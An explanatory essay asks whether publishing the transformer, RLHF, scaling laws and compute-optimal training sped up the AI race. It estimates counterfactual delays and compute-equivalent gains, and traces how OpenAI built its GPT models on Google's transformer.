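# Whether Publishing Scaling Laws and Training Methods Accelerated the AI Race

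## The papers in question and what it means to accelerate a race

Between June 2017 and March 2022, researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind published many of the methods behind today's large language models, the systems that write the text in ChatGPT and its competitors. Anyone could read the papers, including the researchers' commercial rivals. These companies now compete to build the most capable AI systems, as do the United States and China, in what is called the AI race. Some researchers think the papers sped up the race and so left less time to make the systems safe. Others reply that rivals would soon have reached the same results on their own. The disagreement still matters because laboratories must choose what to publish, including findings that help people forecast how fast AI will improve.

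### Training a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Its parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts, store what it has learned.

Loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, then averaging over a test passage. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3.0, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the loss to about 0.7.

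Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More parameters and more tokens both raise it. Most of it goes into pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material, to suit it to a task or change how it behaves. One way to fine-tune is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the developers that make them.

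### The publications

- June 2017, the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced a network design that processes all the tokens of a passage at once, so that many chips can share the work of training.
- June 2017, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred.
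- September 2019, RLHF for language. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to text and steered a model's style with only 5,000 human comparisons.
- January 2020, scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss falls as model size, data and training compute grow, and found the fall regular enough for a simple formula to predict.
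- May 2020, GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a model of 175 billion parameters, ten times the size of any earlier model of its type, that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without fine-tuning.
- January 2022, chain-of-thought prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked solutions into the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, and so got large models to write out intermediate steps and solve more problems.
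- March 2022, InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and their raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.
- March 2022, compute-optimal training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split of a fixed compute budget and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

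Companies began using each other's results almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a transformer, an architecture that came from Google. Brown and colleagues cited the smooth trend in loss as a reason to expect that a much larger model would learn better from examples. DeepMind's work on compute-optimal training started from OpenAI's scaling laws and corrected them. Wei's team at Google tried chain-of-thought prompting on both OpenAI's and Google's models.

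Training compute grew by a factor of roughly 14,000 between the larger translation model of Vaswani and colleagues and GPT-3. The translation model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three and a half days on eight chips. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took roughly 3.15 × 10²³, according to a rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues of about six operations per parameter for each token. Recurrent networks, which the transformer displaced, were poorly suited to such growth because they read a passage in order. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the network must finish its calculation for one token before it can begin the next, so extra chips cannot shorten the wait.

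Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning their largest RLHF model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) A developer that already has a strong pre-trained model can therefore adopt a fine-tuning method quickly, while a published recipe for pre-training is of little use to anyone who cannot pay for the chips.

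### Four things that acceleration can mean

A paper might accelerate a race by helping the leading developer reach some capability sooner than it otherwise would have. It might narrow the gap between the leader and its followers. It might let more developers compete. Or it might draw more money, chips and people into the field as a whole.

Ben Cottier gave a similar list in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies of how GPT-3 and models like it spread from one developer to others. His list was the date at which the leader arrives, who leads, by what margin, and how many plausible contenders there are. In his account, the last three affect how hard everyone competes, and therefore the date.

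Publishing a training method can help a competitor catch up without making a new capability first appear any sooner. Suppose laboratory A has found a better method and kept it private. A will finish a model with some new capability in month 24, because it has to wait until then for its chips. Laboratory B would finish such a model in month 42 without the method, or in month 30 if A published it. Publication would cut A's lead from eighteen months to six, but the first such model would still appear in month 24.

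Now suppose that A sees B catching up and cuts three months of testing to stay ahead. The model comes out in month 21, so publication has brought the frontier forward after all. A learned nothing from its own paper, but it released sooner because of competition from B. If B had found the method and published it instead, A might have used it to extend its lead, which would also have brought the frontier forward.

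Which of these effects counts as harm depends on what worries you. People who think safety research needs more years will look at the date of the frontier, while those who think a leader needs time to stop and test will look at the margin. The second group would consider A's paper harmful even if the frontier date stayed at month 24.

### How a paper helps a rival

The most valuable thing in a paper may be simply the news that an approach is worth funding. A laboratory considering a very large training run has to consider that it might waste the money, and a competitor's success removes much of that doubt. Rethink Priorities concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI published, but had not realized how useful such models are or how predictably they improve with size. If that is right, a one-page announcement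 with a convincing demonstration would have had most of the full paper's effect on competitors.

A paper also supplies a method, and methods differ greatly in how much work they take to copy. Vaswani and colleagues published their equations, layer sizes and training schedule, but a reader still had to build the model. Chain-of-thought prompting takes almost no work to copy, because Wei and colleagues published the eight worked examples they had typed into the prompt of an existing model.

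Publishing also spares rivals some failed experiments. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's ratio of width to depth can vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on loss, so nobody who believed them needed to search that range again. Wei's team tried having the model print a row of dots in place of its reasoning, to test whether extra computation alone would help, and placing the reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than ordinary prompting. Without these negative results, a rival would have had to run the experiments itself. Rethink Priorities estimated that publishing all the training settings for a model of GPT-3's type saves someone replicating it about 8 per cent of the total compute cost, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 20 per cent. A result published with confidence can also mislead readers, as Hoffmann and colleagues believed the advice to put most new compute into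 larger models had done.

Publicity can also speed up a race by bringing in money and talent. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities highest among the factors that made similar models easier or more likely to be built without being strictly necessary, above sponsored computing power and open-source tools. Estimates of the money involved are very loose. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF, published a post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One reader guessed in the comments that ChatGPT was equivalent to some $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set Google and Microsoft racing and raised OpenAI's valuation. The reader credited most of that to RLHF. But ChatGPT was a product, and it is far from obvious how much of its effect was due to papers that had been public for years. Christiano's *Thoughts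 on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for sharing what models can and cannot do, while granting that this may increase investment.

These routes lead to different kinds of acceleration. News that a large, risky investment has succeeded helps companies that can afford a similar one, so it narrows the lead more than it adds competitors. The same goes for chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, since Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. A cheap fine-tuning method that makes a small model more useful can let newcomers join the race.

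### Would others have found it anyway?

Each of these effects is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the paper. If another group was a month from the same result, readers got it a month sooner because of the paper. This gap is the counterfactual delay, and most of the argument about the papers is over how long it was.

The papers themselves offer some support for the view that the delay was short. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm used the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work at a much larger scale. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, was already a common addition to recurrent networks, and several groups were trying other ways to avoid computing one token at a time. Researchers had trained models to write intermediate steps in 2017 and again in 2021.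 On this view, the ideas were already circulating, and better hardware and larger models were making each of them more obviously worth trying.

Christiano (2023) argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies human examples, works nearly as well as RLHF, and that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would use it. One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* said that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good regardless, because he was a reinforcement-learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3's success.

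Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, disputed this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). They pointed out that few people work at the cutting edge, and that what seems obvious to one of them may not occur to anyone else for a long time. If every researcher justifies a small push by saying that others would soon have made it, the pushes add up. In the discussion that followed, they also denied that the field was bound to take its present path. Without GPT-2 and GPT-3 to make scaling famous, they argued, it might have continued with symbolic methods or many small networks. This is the boldest claim that publication mattered, and precedents for RLHF or attention do not refute it, because an idea may be in print for years before anyone spends millions on it. Rethink Priorities guessed a delay of six months for GPT-3 and the scaling laws together, with a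 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months.

The other main argument for taking even a delay of months seriously is that progress compounds, with an early gain becoming the base for later ones, so that a small push now brings dangerous systems much closer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that this does not follow from the exponential growth that *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* assumes. If capability grows in proportion to itself, dC/dt = kC, and a paper multiplies C at one moment by 1 + g, then every later threshold arrives earlier by ln(1 + g)/k, whether it was two years away or twenty. If capability doubles every twelve months and the paper raises it by 10 per cent, each threshold arrives about 1.7 months earlier. The gap in capability with and without the paper keeps widening, but the gap in dates stays fixed at the time the field would have needed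 to make the same gain.

Conjecture's reply used the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20 per cent a year and is worth far more than $2 billion a decade later. It would be worth about $12.4 billion. But if the same discovery were made a year later, the investment would reach $12.4 billion a year later, which is Shah's point again. Compounding shifts dates by more than the original delay only if a paper raises the rate of growth k, and not just the level of C. A paper could do that by drawing new investors into the field, so the compounding argument is most likely to hold for effects on total investment.

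Christiano expected the opposite correction. Building hardware, training new staff and developing products all take time, which would later limit a gain in how good AI looks today. He thought it very plausible that speeding up the visible state of AI by one year would bring the whole timeline forward by only about half a year. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, offered a little evidence against him. In the group's unpublished data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards, which would mean that such a gain neither fades nor grows. The commenter warned that the data were limited and the statistics not remotely rigorous.

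## How to estimate the speed-up from one publication

Nobody can rerun 2017 without the transformer paper, so every estimate of its effect is indirect. Researchers have looked at how soon other groups found the same result, how long rivals took to copy it, how much compute the method saves and how much money it attracted. They have guessed when this evidence was not enough to produce an estimate.

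### Second discoveries and copies

The most direct evidence of how long others would have taken without the publication is a second group that reached the same result without having read the first group's paper. But one such pair is very little evidence. If other groups find the result at random and at a constant rate, a gap of three months between the two results is compatible, at 90 per cent confidence, with an average wait of between one month and nearly five years. Narrowing that range would take many pairs, which are hard to collect because there are few important papers.

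Publication also hides some evidence of independent discovery. Once a paper is out, a group halfway to the same result may drop the work or turn it into a follow-up, leaving no record of a second discovery. A lack of duplicates is therefore poor evidence that the result would have come much later without the paper. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count groups that were never independent. In the 2023 argument over RLHF, one critic refused to count Anthropic as a second discoverer because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

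Publication dates can also be misleading. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew. If someone else had published it in 2020 instead, the year's delay would probably have slowed the field very little.

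Replication times are easier to collect, as Ben Cottier did for GPT-3. They measure how long a rival needs with the paper, but the speed-up also depends on how long the rival would have needed without it. A rival might replicate a result quickly because the paper included all the necessary details, or because the rival had almost worked them out already. Slow replication might mean that the paper was little help, or that the rival was waiting for chips or saw no reason to build the model. Methods that companies kept secret offer a useful comparison, provided they were about as hard to discover as the published ones.

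### What a method is worth in compute

Another approach is to measure the method itself, without considering rivals. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to provide the same benefit without it. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute has a gain of 3.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an added term for time:

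L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b capture the improvement that bigger models and more data cannot explain. On this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this is about a 22,000-fold gain.

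To isolate the transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues allowed its loss to differ from that of other designs by a constant factor. They estimated a gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. For compute-optimal training, they compared the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas directly and found a gain of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for one the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They warned that their statistical model could not reliably measure the effects of particular innovations, and that experiments would do this better.

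Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were modest. SwiGLU, a newer version of the simple function inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding token order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving from an LSTM (long short-term memory network, the leading recurrent design before the transformer) to the modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even with other people's estimates for better data and two further innovations included, the total was only about 76, far below 22,000.

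Their explanation is that the largest gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers over a range of small sizes and fitted the loss above a floor of 1.9 to a power of training compute, C:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer of roughly the 2017 design. When two methods share an exponent, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach the same loss. By these figures, the exponents differ and the multiple changes with scale: the transformer's advantage grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in compute.

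The curves, extended to their figure of 1.3 × 10²² operations for a 2023 training budget, give a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers trained on Kaplan's advice about model size. Switching to compute-optimal training multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else they tested multiplies it by a further 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total are calculated using logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72 per cent, compute-optimal training for about 16 and the rest for about 12.

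The figure of 352 is much less certain than the ranking. It relies on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM, and the final experiments took only three days on eight graphics processors. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent either way, while keeping the loss they had measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They gave a total of 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, then revised it to 3,360. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The two big transitions still made up most of the progress in every variant they tried.

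Josephson sorts innovations in a similar way. Compute-independent innovations help at every size, while compute-dependent ones have little effect, or even do harm, until the training run is large. His team got a combined gain of 3.5 from three compute-independent innovations on a model of 165 million parameters. He classifies the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. His team tested at only one size, so this classification relies heavily on earlier papers.

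A paper about a compute-dependent method mainly helps rivals who can afford large training runs. It may also save them more time than one would guess from its equations, because a small-scale test of the same idea would have looked disappointing. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips. If Josephson is right, the leading companies would have found such methods long before anyone else, even without each other's papers.

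The measured gain also depends on what you compare the method with. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of ever larger modern transformers improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against slightly older transformers. The right comparison for a publication is whatever rivals would have used without it. Others were also trying to replace recurrent networks in 2017, so the LSTM is probably too weak a baseline, and 352 is probably too high an estimate of what the paper itself contributed.

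How much of the progress came from methods is also disputed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the change in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the improvement in training text over the same years. Taken at face value, their result implies that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better selection and cleaning of data. If so, papers on model design account for less of that progress than their fame suggests.

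### From compute to months

A gain in compute becomes a gain in time once we know how fast the field is moving. Effective compute is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows G-fold a year, the field takes t years to grow by a factor of k, where G^t = k. So a method with gain k is worth

t = ln k / ln G years.

Ho and colleagues estimated that effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold between 2014 and 2023, which is roughly 14-fold a year. With G = 15 and k = 3, the method is worth 1.10 / 2.71, or about 0.4 years. The same sum for the measured gains gives:

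| Method | Source of estimate | Gain (k) | Months at G = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.17 | 0.7 |
| Compute-optimal training | Ho and colleagues | 1.75 to 4 | 2.5 to 6.1 |
| Compute-optimal training | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Transformer | Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 8.7 (5.3 to 17) |
| Transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | 26 |

Ho and colleagues' own estimate of the transformer's speed-up was nearly two years, because they divided by the growth of algorithms alone. Better algorithms would take that long to make up for losing the transformer if nobody bought more chips. Developers kept buying more chips, so the shorter figure is the better guide to dates.

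The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all around three- or fourfold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a capability someone has already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

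Anson Ho now also doubts his 2024 estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that his model wrongly treated every laboratory's software as equally good at any given date, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than he estimated. His best guess is now that software improves tenfold a year, counting better data and later stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times.

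The formula uses the logarithm of G, so the estimate is not very sensitive to G. If physical compute grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Ho's data, a method with a gain of 3 is equivalent to 6.6 months of progress at Gundlach's rate and 2.3 months at MIRI's highest rate. These rates differ nearly fortyfold on how fast algorithms improve, but the resulting estimates differ less than threefold, and for the transformer the size of k matters far more.

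Adding up the months for several methods will usually overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues changed four components of the modern transformer back to older versions at once. Multiplying the four separate estimates predicted a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold (or 2.7-fold when comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves). At G = 15, the predicted gain equals 5.6 months and the 1.33-fold gain equals 1.3 months. When researchers have tuned parts of a network to work together, replacing just one makes the network perform badly, so each part looks more valuable than it is.

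### How long the gain lasts

Those figures describe what the field would lose by never having the method, whereas a publication usually changes only when the field gets it.

The method with a gain of 3 is worth 4.9 months. If another group would have published it six months later, a capability that comes within reach on the day the paper appears arrives 4.9 months early, because the field would have needed that long to reach it without the method. A capability that the field reaches in month four arrives only two months early, because the other group's paper would have put it within reach in month six. The paper does not change the dates of capabilities reached from month six onwards. It can bring a capability forward by at most the time the method is worth or the delay until the other group would have published, whichever is smaller. Compounding alone does not change this limit, as Rohin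 Shah's reply to Conjecture implies.

The speed-up can be zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of scale dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If the necessary chips are two years away, publishing such an algorithm one year early does not change when the capability appears.

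An early gain causes a lasting shift only if it feeds into something that accumulates, most obviously later research, but also money. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, started from Kaplan's scaling laws. A chain of studies that starts six months early may finish six months early, if nothing else was holding the field up. Better models can also make researchers more productive. If they work 10 per cent faster during the six months, the field permanently gains about 0.6 months of research.

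### Extra money and expert guesses

One can convert extra investment into time by estimating how long the field would otherwise have taken to spend the same amount. Suppose that progress depends on total spending to date, that the field spends $200 billion a year, and that a publication brings in an additional $10 billion. The field then reaches each level of total spending 10/200 of a year, or about 2.6 weeks, sooner. If annual spending grows by half each year, it will reach $450 billion after two years, and the same $10 billion will then put the field only about 1.2 weeks ahead.

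The effect of a single investment fades unless it earns profits that go back into AI or persuades other investors to follow. Ten billion dollars spent on larger training runs should advance the frontier more than the same sum spent on applications. Some of the money might also have gone into AI anyway. The method is useful mainly because it makes people state these assumptions. People who applied it to ChatGPT estimated speed-ups of one to sixteen weeks.

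Experts can consider things that leave no record, such as how seriously a rival was considering a project before it read the paper. Rethink Priorities' estimate of the delay for GPT-3 and the scaling laws was such a guess. But nobody learns how long the delay would have been, so experts can't find out when they are wrong. They may also have written the papers or competed with the people who did, which could bias them. Ho remarks that his estimate of algorithmic progress may depend on "what I had for breakfast that morning". Estimating the effect of one paper is harder still, because it also requires imagining what everyone else would have done. I would trust such a guess more if it gave separate figures for the value of the method, the delay and the extra money, because other people could then dispute each figure.

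### Whether the claims add up

One way to check an estimate of a publication's effect is to credit the other major causes on the same scale and see whether the total is plausible. Paul Christiano did this in the 2023 argument over RLHF, when a reader credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment. He objected that OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google and Microsoft, the transformer and GPT-3 must also have had large effects, and that crediting each of them on that scale would give a total far larger than the amount by which investment could have varied.

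The objection is a good one, but he later corrected the arithmetic. When causes are independent, their variances add up, rather than their effect sizes. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean. Suppose 100 independent causes can each push investment $10 billion above or below its expected level. Some push up while others push down, so most of the movement cancels. The total variance is 100 × ($10 billion)², which makes the standard deviation $100 billion, compared with the $1,000 billion that simple addition would give. An effect of $10 billion is therefore quite possible in a field whose investment might easily have been $100 billion higher or lower, and it explains 1 per cent of the variance.

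The correction assumes that the causes are independent, but in AI they often are not. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3, which depended on the transformer. If each pair of the 100 causes had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would rise to about $330 billion. If the true standard deviation were only $100 billion, the typical effect of one cause would then have to be about $3 billion.

Double counting can also occur when causes depend on each other. If a model needs both the transformer and a large stock of chips, removing either one prevents it, so each could be given all the credit. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging what each cause contributes over every possible order of adding the causes. Ho and colleagues used this method to attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models to scaling and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms.

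Such shares take no account of the counterfactual delay, so a method can earn a large one even if its publication changed very little.

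## The transformer: Google's open architecture and its rivals' use of it

Google invented the transformer and published the design, but OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within about a year and later made it famous. Google might still have kept its lead if it had released products sooner, and other groups were already close to similar designs, so publication may account for only part of what followed.

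### How attention works

A recurrent network carries forward a running summary of the text it has processed, so it can connect the last word with the first only if that information is preserved through every step in between. In 2014 researchers added attention, which gives a network direct access to earlier words. The transformer uses attention without recurrence.

For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers. The query represents the information that would help in interpreting the token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply, and the value is that information. Vaswani and colleagues combined them in this formula:

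Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of each key. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when one token's query matches the other's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by those numbers.

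In the sentence "The cat left the box because it was hungry", the query for "it" might score 16 against "cat", 8 against "box" and 0 against "left", leaving aside the other words. Google's model used keys of length 64, so it would divide these scores by √64 to give 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the new representation of "it" comes mostly from "cat". Without the division, "cat" would get 99.97 per cent. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that weights this lopsided hold back training, because small changes to the scores hardly change the weights.

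Each layer runs eight attention calculations in parallel, so that each can pick up a different kind of relation between words. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model also adds a signal to each token that marks its position.

During training the whole text is already known, so the model can practise predicting every token in a passage at once, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each prediction. A recurrent layer needs 1,000 successive steps for a passage of 1,000 tokens, while a self-attention layer needs the same small number of steps for a passage of any length. (When the finished model writes new text, it still produces one token at a time.)

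The transformer saves time, but not always arithmetic. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the work in a self-attention layer grows as n²d and in a recurrent layer as nd². If d is 512, self-attention takes about a tenth of the arithmetic for a sentence of 50 tokens, but about twice as much for a passage of 1,000. Most of self-attention's arithmetic consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very quickly and developers can divide among many chips. Developers could also keep more chips busy with a recurrent network by feeding it more passages at once, but memory limits how many.

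### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation from English into German and French. They used BLEU, a score out of 100 that measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of human translators. These are some of their results, with their estimates of training compute:

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Compute, German (FLOP) | Compute, French (FLOP) |
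|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL (Google, recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (Facebook, convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big transformer beat every earlier system on both German and French, and for French it used less than a sixth of the compute of a single ConvS2S model. The base model, after twelve hours of training, beat all the earlier systems on German but none on French. A rival could see from these results that the design was good and took little compute to try. The results gave no direct evidence that it would make a good general language model, which is what OpenAI wanted it for.

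### OpenAI's use of the paper

OpenAI was already pursuing next-word prediction when the transformer paper came out. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, from April 2017, describes a model trained only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The model also learned to tell praise from complaint. A simple classifier built on it scored 91.8 per cent on a standard sentiment test, where the previous best was 90.2, and the approach could match earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

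Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said in HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI* that OpenAI had been using recurrent networks, which were not up to the task. When the transformer paper came out, it was clear to him "literally the next day" that transformers addressed recurrent networks' trouble in learning long-range connections, and OpenAI switched right away. He was speaking more than five years later, so "the next day" may not be exact, but other accounts also describe a quick start. In a *New Yorker* profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Neil describes how Alec Radford, a young OpenAI engineer, began experimenting soon after the paper and trained a transformer on 7,000 unpublished books.

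GPT-1 followed in June 2018, with 117 million parameters. OpenAI kept the half of Google's network that generates the output and dropped the half that processes the source sentence, since GPT-1 was not designed for translation. According to the encyclopaedia article *GPT-2*, the transformer gave the GPT models a more structured memory than a recurrent network with attention, which helped them apply what they had learned to new tasks. GPT-2 came in February 2019, with 1.5 billion parameters. Radford and his co-authors wrote in the GPT-2 paper that they wanted systems that could do many tasks without a labelled dataset for each. GPT-3, in 2020, was about 1,500 times the size of GPT-1.

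The transformer paper therefore changed OpenAI's tools much more than its plans. GPT-1 also drew on ULMFiT, a method published in January 2018 by two researchers outside Google, which pre-trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia and then fine-tuned it to classify text. Without the transformer, OpenAI could probably have built some kind of GPT-1 on a recurrent network, but getting from there to GPT-3 would have been much harder.

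Google learned from OpenAI's papers too. BERT, Google's own pre-trained transformer, appeared four months after GPT-1, and its developers made one version the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, said in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he had been pleasantly surprised by how well such pre-training worked. When he was asked where ever larger models would lead, he began his answer with what OpenAI had been publishing.

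OpenAI did all this before hiring any of the paper's eight authors. The first to join was Łukasz Kaiser, in 2021, after GPT-3 was finished. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told his staff in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* (2023). Dean was announcing limits on publication, so he had a reason to stress the point, but OpenAI's early GPT models support his claim.

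All eight authors have since left Google, most of them to found companies:

- Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped found Adept and then Essential AI.
- Aidan Gomez, an intern when he worked on the paper, runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.
- Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo.
- Illia Polosukhin co-founded NEAR Protocol, a blockchain company.
- Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded Inceptive, which designs medicines.
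- Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired the Essential AI team, including Vaswani. Companies were still paying to hire these people years after their best-known idea became free to read. Axios attributes this to things a paper can't convey, such as judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running very large experiments.

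### Why Google published

In 2017 Google's researchers normally published their work. Dean had run his department like a university and encouraged staff to publish prolifically. The freedom to publish also helped Google hire, since researchers build their careers on papers. Google patented the transformer in 2019, but there is no public record of it suing a rival over the patent. It also released the team's software library, tensor2tensor, so others could start from Google's code instead of building a transformer from the equations.

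It was also far from obvious that Google had anything worth hiding. When Gomez and Vaswani finished the paper after twelve weeks of work, Vaswani thought it was going to be a huge deal, while Gomez thought it was "just machine translation", according to Marche's *Was Linguistic AI Created by Accident*. In February 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, asked whether Google should have kept the transformer to itself. Shazeer replied that Google probably did need to see how big the opportunity was, and that this often shows in what other companies are doing. He also said that AI was not a fixed pie and that he was glad the transformer had spread.

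Google might have done little with the transformer if it had kept the design secret, since it had to learn the invention's value from its rivals. When "Attention Is All You Need" came out, the people most eager to build ever larger next-word predictors were at OpenAI, while the best design for the job was at Google. The paper made that design available to OpenAI, and so may have advanced the frontier of AI as well as narrowing Google's lead.

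### Why Google released late

Google had a working chatbot, Meena, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dean told Patel that many employees locked down at home during the pandemic enjoyed chatting with it over lunch. He said Google held back partly because a search company wants to be right all the time, and such models often got facts wrong. They might also produce offensive replies. He said Google did not quite appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet.

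These reasons had nothing to do with the paper. If Google had published it but also released Meena to the public in 2020, OpenAI would still have had the transformer, but Google would have had a head start of about two years in learning what people wanted from a chatbot. If Google had instead kept the transformer secret and been just as cautious about products, OpenAI would have been slower, but Google's own chatbot would still have stayed inside the company.

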